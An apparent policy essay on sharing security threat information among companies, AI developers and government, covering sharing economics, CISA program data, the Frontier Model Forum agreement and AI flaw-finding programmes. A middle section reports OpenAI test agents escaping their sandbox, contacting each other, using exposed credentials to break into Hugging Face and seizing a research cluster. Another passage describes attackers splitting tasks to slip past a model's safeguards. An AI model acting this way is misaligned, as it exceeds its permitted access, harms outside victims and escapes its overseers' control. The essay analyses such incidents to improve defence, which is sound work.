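A company that receives other companies' warnings might spend less on its own security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models this choice. In the model, a company without shared information spends until another dollar on security would save it less than a dollar in expected losses. With sharing, each company spends less because the others' information gives it some protection. It can still end up safer, depending on how the shared information changes the return on its own spending.

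A simplified example shows why companies might still refuse to share. Suppose each of two banks wants 12 units of protection, and each unit costs $1 million. If a bank shares what it learns, the other gets half a unit of protection for every unit the first buys. The table shows one bank's spending, in millions of dollars.

| | The other bank shares | The other bank withholds |
|---|---|---|
| This bank shares | 8 | 12 |
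| This bank withholds | 6 | 12 |

If both banks share, each buys 8 units and gets another 4 from its rival. If one withholds, its rival has to buy all 12 units itself, while the withholding bank gets 6 units from its rival's work and buys only 6. Withholding saves it 2 units, even though sharing would have had no direct cost. If both banks withhold for this reason, each has to buy 12.

Gordon and colleagues concluded that companies need some incentive to keep sharing. In the example, a center could provide one by expelling members that contribute nothing, so a bank that withheld warnings would spend 12 instead of 8. This problem is easier to fix than the one in the precaution game, where each developer also stood to lose sales. But the center has to be able to tell whether a quiet member is withholding warnings or has not been attacked.

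In Gal-Or and Ghose's model (*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, 2005), by contrast, sharing information and spending on security are complements, meaning that when a company does more of one, doing more of the other becomes more profitable. The model has two companies that compete for customers and choose their prices, how much to spend on security and how much information to share. Better security attracts customers, while sharing risks leaking damaging information.

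In the model, companies with similar products gain more from sharing security information than companies with very different ones. Their customers can easily switch, so they have to compete hard on price, and greater security raises demand and lets both charge more. Larger companies also gain more from sharing. But if part of the gain comes from higher prices, customers pay for some of it, so the companies' profits don't reliably show whether the public is better off.

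The two models differ mainly in whether customers respond to security. The kind of information probably matters too. A bank can load a list of malicious addresses into its firewall and do less searching of its own, so the list replaces some spending. But it needs skilled staff to use a description of a new attack method, so that kind of warning could make hiring them more worthwhile.

### What the measurements found

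The best public record of a sharing program covers CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, which the agency set up in 2016. Participants connect their computers to a government server to send and receive threat indicators. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, who audits the program, published its yearly figures in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

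| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 105 |

One or two contributors caused the largest swings in the number of indicators shared. The number fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022 because a federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns about moving data into the system, according to The Washington Times (2024). That agency had supplied about 9 million indicators. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been at most about 2.3 million.

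Participation in CISA's information-sharing program peaked in 2020 and fell 65% over the next four years. Auditors attributed the drop partly to CISA's lack of a plan to recruit and keep members that supplied data, The Record reported. The program costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant it had in 2024.

Participation and the volume of shared indicators both grew in 2019 and 2020, but DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in the quality of the information. It was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats" (quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*).

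The participants that the auditors interviewed for the 2025 report found the system useful. The auditors had asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all of them private. Companies that had stopped paying attention to the indicators had little reason to reply, so the ten probably give too favourable a picture.

Academics have found similar problems in threat feeds, the streams of indicators that companies buy or download. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading commercial providers. For 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to follow, the providers' indicators overlapped by an average of 2.5% to 4%. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one provider listed it about a month after the other on average.

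Small overlaps between providers' lists suggest that each provider sees only a small part of what attackers do. Suppose two providers each list 1,000 indicators and have 30 in common. If both had drawn them at random from the same pool, the pool would contain about 33,000 (1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30), and the two together would have found about 6% of it. Real providers do not draw at random, because they have different customers in different countries. The calculation is therefore only a rough guide, but it still gives companies a reason to combine what they know.

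Free feeds can be slow too. Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020), in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, followed 24 of them for 14 months and found that most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before they were listed. In the example of the 50 banks, the attacker would have finished ten days before the listing. The study also found that blocking every listed address could cut off many harmless websites, because several sites often share one address.

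These figures describe indicators and participants. The attacks that sharing prevented are much harder to count, because a company that blocks an attack may never learn what the attacker would have done next. Supporters point to particular cases instead. Wiley Rein, a law firm, credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. The firm says cooperation between companies and the government contained the attackers in the United States and produced warnings for 80 other countries. The FBI praised that cooperation, but the attack was so serious that companies might have helped without the Act.

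### Why some centers work better than others

A company that reports an attack admits that somebody got past its defenses, so it has to trust other members not to tell customers, journalists or regulators. People who have met and worked together tend to trust each other more easily, which gives small centers an advantage. Free riding is also easier to notice in a small center.

The government's automated exchange lacks much of this. Any company that signs the terms of use can join, and contributors may not know who will read what they send. CISA does not tell other federal agencies who submitted an indicator unless the contributor agrees. That protects companies from embarrassment but makes it harder for recipients to judge whether the source is reliable or ask it a question.

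Recipients need an explanation with each indicator. A hospital that receives only an address cannot tell whether a gang is using that address to steal patient records or whether it sent some spam two years ago. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence and found that they cared less about complete coverage than about saving their analysts' time. They wanted a selection they could rely on.

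Somebody has to select the useful items, and volunteers or software can do only part of that work. The 10.3 million items shared through the government's exchange in 2024 come to about 28,000 a day. Spending one minute on each would take nearly 60 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Software therefore has to sort them, but it can discard the most useful ones.

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members, published a list of malicious websites during the pandemic. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) found that the group mostly collected information already available from existing security sources. It automatically checked members' reports against the verdicts of established security products, which kept false alarms low but also rejected many websites that those products had not yet identified. The volunteers contributed proportionally more new information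 on COVID-19, the subject that had brought them together. Existing detection systems had already identified only 25% of the listed sites related to COVID-19, compared with 58% of the whole list, but those sites made up only a few percent of the list.

A small, expert center can still leave the public exposed. A large bank can pay membership fees and employ people to act on every warning, while a rural hospital may have one technician who also has other duties. If the center's members share reports only with one another, the hospital may not learn about an attack until it is attacked too. Centers can reduce this problem by publishing a version of each report with the clear label as soon as doing so would not help the attacker.

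### What AI developers can copy

Frontier developers are few enough that they can insist from the start that every member contribute, and they could pay analysts to check and explain the reports. To judge whether the system works, they could count the reports that led a member to stop an attacker or repair a safeguard, and measure how quickly the member acted. The total number of reports would be a much less useful measure, especially if one developer supplied most of them.

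AI developers would also need legal protection that clearly covers AI and doesn't expire every few months. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the 2015 Act does not specifically address AI. The Act probably covers a warning that a gang is using a model to break into a hospital's network, since the gang threatens a computer system, but probably not a warning about a person who asks several chatbots how to grow a dangerous virus. Adding a new definition of AI would not necessarily change that if the Act still applied only to cybersecurity threats.

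Privacy is harder to protect in AI than in conventional cybersecurity. A server address usually reveals little about an innocent person, but the best evidence that somebody is misusing a chatbot may be the conversation itself. Removing the user's name may not be enough, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families. If a developer removes these details too, other developers may no longer recognise the method of misuse. The Act also leaves contracts and terms of service in force, so a developer that has promised to keep conversations confidential would still have to do so.

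Developers could often share a short description of the method and technical details of the account instead of the actual words. They would need a stricter procedure for the few cases in which others have to see those words.

A warning may also reveal to rivals what a model can do. Suppose a developer reports that its unreleased model broke into a test network in 20 minutes. Rivals learn that the danger is urgent, but also how far ahead the developer is and perhaps what it plans to sell next. The Act's antitrust exemption does not cover exchanges about future competitive plans. If the developer leaves out the model's performance, rivals may not take the warning seriously enough. An independent analyst could read the full report and tell rivals only how urgent the danger is and what to look for.

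Mistakes could also hurt people more. If a bank wrongly blocks a server, its customers may lose access to a website for a few hours. A researcher could lose access to most of the best models if five AI developers close her accounts because one misread her questions about viruses. Each developer should therefore check the evidence, make its own decision, and give her a way to appeal. Separate decisions would also make it harder to describe the closures as a boycott, which the Act does not protect.

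Developers cannot see some misuse, such as an attacker running an open model on his own computer, so they cannot report it. The victim, such as a hospital, may be the first to notice the attack, so an information-sharing center made up only of AI developers would miss some of the most useful warnings.

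## How AI developers share threat information

In March 2025, six of the largest AI developers agreed to warn one another about threats involving their most advanced models. The agreement is voluntary, so how much they share depends on how useful a warning is to the companies that receive it and how much sending it could harm the company that does so.

### What developers could tell one another

Developers build their models in similar ways, so many flaws affect several models. Suppose a company discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, and finds that it also works on four rival models. If the company warned its rivals, they could fix their models before criminals found the same prompt, which would protect the people those criminals might have attacked. The company risks little by sharing the prompt if it has already fixed its own model. If it hasn't, it is giving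 its rivals instructions for misusing its product, which any of them could leak.

Developers can also share descriptions of malicious accounts with each other. An attacker banned by one company can open an account with another the same day. The second company can recognize him more easily if it knows, for example, that he pays for 40 accounts with one card or sends requests at a steady rate all night. The company that banned him gains little by sharing this information, and by doing so it may break a promise to protect customers' privacy or wrongly accuse a customer.

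If a developer shares test results showing that a new model can break into hospital networks, rivals with slightly weaker models learn what to test for, and hospitals get time to prepare. But sharing the results also reveals how far ahead the developer is, and the government may overreact. When the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models in June 2026, the company said the trigger was only a narrow jailbreak. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) compared the episode to a "pickup game" in which officials and companies made up the rules as they went along. A developer that expects similar treatment has a reason to keep alarming test results to itself.

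Companies probably have the strongest reasons to hide incidents involving their own agents, since admitting one can lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. But reports of these incidents can be the most valuable, because the victim learns who broke in and how, and other developers can check whether their own test environments have the same weakness.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

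The six companies that signed the agreement were the members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only members could take part, and the agreement covered three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities: weaknesses that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
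- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be responsible and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The published definitions leave some gaps. The threats category is about attacks on models, so it might not cover a gang that pays for a model and uses it to attack a hospital. No category covers incidents with a developer's own agents, although a developer could report the capabilities the agents showed.

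The Forum tested information sharing before the companies signed the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to be notified. Under the agreement, a member decides whether it has information worth sharing, checks that it fits one of the three categories, and sends it through a confidential channel. The Forum designed this channel to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

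Recipients can use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. If one company learned that a rival's model could find software flaws unusually well, it could use this to design a safety test but not to plan a competing product. But it would be hard to prove that the company's product team had never heard about it. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

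The Frontier Model Forum has disclosed little about how its members use the agreement. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used that information to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. It planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside the Forum. In May it called the first year's results "promising".

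The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public statements on the subject. None of them gives the number of warnings, how quickly members acted on them, or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. The Forum's director told a House subcommittee in June that channels for frontier AI should "focus on signal rather than volume" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Putting quality over quantity is sensible, given how little the government's totals revealed about its own exchange. But descriptions of a few cases would be better evidence of quality than the word "promising".

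### Signs of model copying

The most specific report on what members share is about attempts to copy their models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Toner (2026) explained to a Senate committee that distillation means prompting one model and training another on its outputs. It is adversarial when someone does this on a large scale against the terms of service.

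Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) summarised the same report, so it is not independent confirmation. But the report is plausible, because all three companies had described copying attempts in February and so had evidence to compare. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what competition law lets companies share, and said in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, but he did not say that members were already exchanging such evidence.

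Meserole argued that copying endangers the public because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. If somebody then releases the copy openly, anyone can misuse it. Copying also deprives American AI companies of billions of dollars in profit a year, according to an estimate by US officials cited in Business Today. So even if the report is right, it is little evidence of whether developers would share as readily when only outsiders stood to gain.

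### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in the test escaped from their closed environment and began looking for the answers online. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers, might have them. OpenAI later published a technical report on the attack, which, together with Hugging Face's account, gives this sequence:

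| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's agents reach the internet. |
| 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems and copy some private data and code. |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. It knows that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents. |
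| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 | OpenAI admits publicly that its models were responsible. |

On 17 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were discussing the attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents had carried it out. They made the connection almost by accident. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account on another service that the agents had used to store files.

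### What a working channel could have shortened

A channel could have helped the companies make this connection sooner. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack in general terms but did not list the servers and accounts involved. If Hugging Face had privately sent such a list to the main AI developers on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server that day, four days earlier than it did. If Hugging Face already had the server's name when the attack ended on 13 July, sharing it then could have saved a week.

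An earlier warning would have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents turned back to its own network between 13 and 19 July and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI might have stopped them if it had known what they had just done elsewhere. Hugging Face would have learned who was responsible, but the break-in was already over.

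Only OpenAI could have given Hugging Face a warning that might have prevented the break-in. In May, OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face credentials that they found exposed on the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack. Still, if it had told Hugging Face at the time, Hugging Face might have searched for other exposed credentials and cancelled them. On 10 July, the agents found 14 more in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site and used some of them in the attack.

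OpenAI could not have sent that warning without understanding what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to the same kind of test but advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not understand the messages' significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. An outside channel would not have fixed these failures. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been enough time to call Hugging Face or stop the test.

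Hugging Face, the victim, had some of the most useful evidence. But it was also not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement restricted sharing to members, so it could not take part in the developers' exchange of information.

A channel could also have helped the investigation. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse records of the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests because the models could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. If each developer had a contact who could quickly verify a victim, investigators could choose from more models. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face this kind of access through its program for trusted defenders. One advantage of running the model locally was that the stolen credentials in the records never left Hugging Face's systems.

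### What public reports give defenders

Companies can also warn everybody at once by publishing what they find. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it linked to the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's model Claude to break into other organisations' systems. Its operators pretended to be security testers and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), humans only supervised the attack, and Anthropic's monitoring detected it.

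The report gave other developers an attack method to look for in their own customers' requests. It also warned companies with no connection to Anthropic that an attacker could now delegate most of the work to a model. CNAS argued that the case shows why AI companies and the government need to share information. A target's security staff can see someone entering their network, but they may be unable to tell that an AI model is directing the attack, or whose model it is.

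Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published any threat indicators. Without them, other companies could not search their records for the same attackers, and outsiders could not check Anthropic's account.

That criticism is fair, though developers can have good reasons to hold indicators back for a while. If a developer publishes an address during an attack, the attackers will know to stop using it. The developer could first share the indicators privately with the targets and other defenders, then publish them once the attackers had moved on. The indicators would be less useful for blocking attacks by then, but companies could still use them to check whether someone had broken in months earlier.

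### Four designs

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is one way for developers to share threat information. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another, an information sharing and analysis center for AI (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the White House's cybersecurity office. An AI-ISAC could include banks, hospitals and power companies as well as developers.

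Seven months later, the center was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue". Nick Andersen, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

Some people in the field doubt that AI needs a separate center. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing center, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centers. Meserole likewise told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. A new center might compete with IT-ISAC and with the organization Meserole represents. Still, companies already have several places to send a warning. For example, CISA (2025) published a voluntary procedure for reporting AI incidents and flaws to the government and its partners.

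A fusion center would bring company and government analysts together to combine their information. Hersman argues for one on the grounds that officials hold secret intelligence about who wants to misuse AI and how, while developers know what their models can do. She is particularly concerned about biological weapons, because companies and the government have no established channel for sharing information about how AI might help people make them. A developer might notice strange questions about a virus without knowing that an intelligence agency is already watching the person who asked them.

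The government has built a similar system for software flaws. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which AI developers, security companies and infrastructure operators coordinate repairs. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House would not name the participating companies. Participation is voluntary, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* warned companies to consider how liability and confidentiality would work before joining.

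Companies have other reasons to be cautious about government channels. A new Homeland Security council for critical infrastructure lacks its predecessor's liability protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The White House also left CISA, which works with infrastructure operators every day, out of a new AI task force. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) said this could make it harder for the task force to work with those operators.

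In mandatory incident reporting, a law decides what a company must disclose. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these reports, which go to an authority after a defined event, from information sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions. The Forum warned that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports and that broad definitions can bury serious incidents among trivial ones. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions, but officials can indeed receive more reports than they can read.

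The table compares the four designs. The entries for the AI-ISAC and the fusion center are expectations based on the proposals.

| Design | Membership | Speed | Confidentiality | Companies that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers-only forum | The Forum's six members | Potentially hours, because researchers can contact one another directly | High, with limits on how recipients use information | Neither send nor receive warnings |
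| AI-ISAC | Developers and infrastructure companies that join | Somewhat slower if analysts check each report | Lower, because more organisations see each warning | Might receive public versions |
| Fusion center | Selected companies and government agencies | Fast within the center, slower if officials must declassify something | High towards the public, but agencies may see company data | Depend on officials to warn them |
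| Mandatory incident reports | Every developer the law covers | After an incident, by a legal deadline | Set by the law | Must report anyway, unless they are exempt or outside its reach |

An AI-ISAC would probably have helped most in the Hugging Face case, if Hugging Face had joined. It could have sent the server's name to every major developer at once. A fusion center might have done the same, but only if someone there had passed the name on. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack by 16 July, but the two companies still had to make the connection themselves.

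Mandatory reporting would not have sped up the attribution, because OpenAI could not report an incident it had not recognised as its own. A duty to report near misses might have made OpenAI take the events of May more seriously. But the Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better suited to such early signs, and OpenAI belonged to one at the time.

The best arrangement is probably an exchange open to both developers and victims, together with a legal duty to report serious incidents. The duty would also apply to developers that refuse to join the exchange.

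### Privacy

If the largest developers exchanged information about suspicious users, they could build a shared file on people who had done nothing wrong. A fusion center could make this worse by giving intelligence agencies access to conversations they would otherwise need a court's permission to read.

Defenders of sharing can reply that OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through stolen credentials, the name of a server and an account used to store files. None of this revealed what any customer had said to a chatbot. The Forum's agreement also lets recipients use the information only for safety and security, which should rule out advertising, for example.

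This reply works well for cyberattacks but less well for biological weapons, where a person's questions may be the only evidence. Developers could require a senior employee to approve sharing in each such case, share only the relevant passages and delete them after a fixed period. For a fusion center, the law could also require officials to get a warrant before seeing anything that identifies a user. The public would still have to trust the companies to follow their own rules, which is hard when outsiders cannot read the agreement.

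### Secrecy

Private sharing could also leave the public worse informed. Six companies might all know that their models can help someone attack a power grid, while the people who depend on the grid know nothing about it. The companies might feel less pressure to publish, because they could say that they had already told everyone who needed to know. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement published by OpenAI (2026) that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", and the same could be said of six companies that share information only with each other.

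Immediate publication can help attackers. If a jailbreak works on five models, publishing it before the developers fix them puts people at risk. That risk justifies delaying publication, but not withholding the information permanently. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering it and published its technical report five weeks later, when it had repaired much of the damage.

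OpenAI controlled much of what outsiders could learn. It asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its agents' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the warning signs from May and June that OpenAI described in its own report. An independent investigator should be able to choose which dates to examine.

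Without helping attackers, the Forum could publish its agreement, with any sensitive technical details removed, and yearly figures on the repairs its warnings led to.

The Forum worries that companies will share less information if sharing it can trigger a legal duty to report. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the duty on the incident itself, whether or not the company has told anyone about it. A developer whose agent broke into a hospital's computer systems would then have to report the break-in, and could not avoid that duty by hiding the incident from its rivals.

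## AI tools that find and repair software flaws for others

A hospital that has been warned of an attack still needs software that attackers can't break into. AI developers can help by using their models to find flaws in widely used software, where one repair can protect everyone who installs it.

### From discovery to installation

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic kept from the general public, found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine, then set up a fake bank site that looked real, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A flaw like this goes through five steps:

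1. Discovery: a model reads the code and looks for mistakes that an attacker could use. For wolfSSL, it also wrote a working attack.
2. Confirmation: a person or program reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and checks whether somebody has already repaired it.
3. Report: the finder privately tells the maintainers, the people responsible for the software. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery or, if the maintainers release a repair within that time, about 45 days after the repair.
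4. Repair: the maintainers change the code, check that the change doesn't break anything else, and release a new version.
5. Installation: everyone who uses the software installs the new version.

The maintainers of wolfSSL have released a fix, but a clinic whose router contains an old copy of the library is exposed until the router's maker sends out an update and somebody installs it.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

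| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a repair | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside review.

AI tools now find possible flaws faster than they can be reviewed, reported and repaired. The outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the possible flaws. Of the 6,009 they confirmed, Anthropic had reported 1,862 to maintainers, and it attributes the delay to limited capacity. Repairs were even slower, with about one in eight of the flaws that maintainers knew about fixed.

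In late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs, which left a backlog of 1,499. By November the backlog had grown to 4,458. Maintainers released about 100 repairs a month in between, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to clear it. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic doesn't notice every repair. Anthropic's totals don't measure whether users have installed the repairs.

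Finding more flaws doesn't by itself make anyone safer. If maintainers can repair 100 flaws a month, they will repair 100 whether a model finds 1,000 or 2,000. The extra discoveries help only if some are more dangerous than the flaws already found, so that maintainers can repair those first. A longer list of unrepaired flaws is also more useful to anyone who steals it.

Companies can repair flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects can. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic explains that these companies were repairing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

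### The main programmes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the code so they could count how many the systems missed, which nobody can do with ordinary software. The systems repaired most of the planted flaws and also found some real ones. Team Atlanta won, and the finalists released their systems as open source, so maintainers can run them without asking a company for access.

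Two Google teams built Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for flaws in real software. In 2024 it found one in SQLite, a database program on most smartphones, and the maintainers repaired the flaw before it appeared in an official release. Google ran the agent itself and reported its findings to maintainers, but did not give them the tool.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within about a month these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. OpenAI began its own programme, Daybreak, in May. Daybreak includes Patch the Planet, in which OpenAI pays security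 researchers to work with maintainers of open-source software. The main partner in Patch the Planet is Trail of Bits, a security company that came second in DARPA's contest.

The table compares the two programmes using the companies' own figures, with the latest results from early November.

| | Glasswing and Anthropic's open-source scans | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | About 50 organisations at first, and about 150 more from June | Security and consulting firms, governments and open-source projects |
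| Main commitment | Up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations | $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months |
| Further support for open source | $35 million in credits | $17 million in credits and direct support |
| Open-source projects | 680 that received reports | 65 under review |
| Open-source findings | 37,966 possible flaws | 1,885 issues |
| Open-source repairs | 629 released | 458 accepted by maintainers |

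OpenAI's *Daybreak* counts repairs that maintainers have accepted, which may not have reached users yet. Anthropic counts repairs that maintainers have released, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims using its public ledger. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw, then adds the details when the disclosure period ends. Outsiders can then confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the details.

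About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. The ledger listed 202 repairs, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, which may explain part of the gap. It had also withdrawn 245 findings, more than the number listed as repaired. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

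Anthropic says that outside firms it hired confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The confirmed findings include flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. According to Garrity, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings: three false alarms, one bug with no effect on security, and one real flaw. Five findings are too few to disprove a figure based on thousands, but they suggest that maintainers apply a stricter standard.

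Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability with both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Anthropic therefore had good reason to call the ability new, but it was not the only company whose model had it.

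Outsiders know less about Daybreak. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation*, OpenAI is still keeping many findings confidential while maintainers work on them.

Repaired flaws are better evidence of an AI tool's usefulness than reported ones, because a maintainer with no stake in the model has decided they were worth fixing. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

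### Staged access

Under staged access, a developer gives selected defenders a powerful model before giving the public the same abilities. The defenders can then repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

Anthropic has widened access in steps. In June it added organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, once they met its security requirements. In August it began to offer a newer model, Mythos 5, through tools that return only a finished product, such as a suggested repair or a security alert. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers can't instruct the model directly, so they can't ask it to write an attack. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work.

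OpenAI also has levels of access. In June it recommended GPT-5.5 with expanded access for most defenders. It reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is more capable and refuses fewer requests, for verified defenders who needed it and accepted closer monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

Defenders' head start ends when attackers get a similar model without safeguards, and open models are the surest source. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long that takes by comparing open and closed models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier in the simulated attacks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

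The US government testing center CAISI (2026) got a similar result for general ability, rating GLM-5.2 about level with a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. But AISI warned that its own estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump of April 2026. AISI's simulated networks also lacked active defenders.

Suppose defenders get a new model on day 0, and an open model matches it between day 120 and day 210. The table follows two flaws, one in a bank's own software and one in a volunteer project that a hospital uses. The bank's two-week repair time is the average Anthropic reported for serious flaws, but the other intervals are invented.

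| Step | Bank's own software | Volunteer project used by a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model finds the flaw | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Reviewer confirms it | Day 15 | Day 90 |
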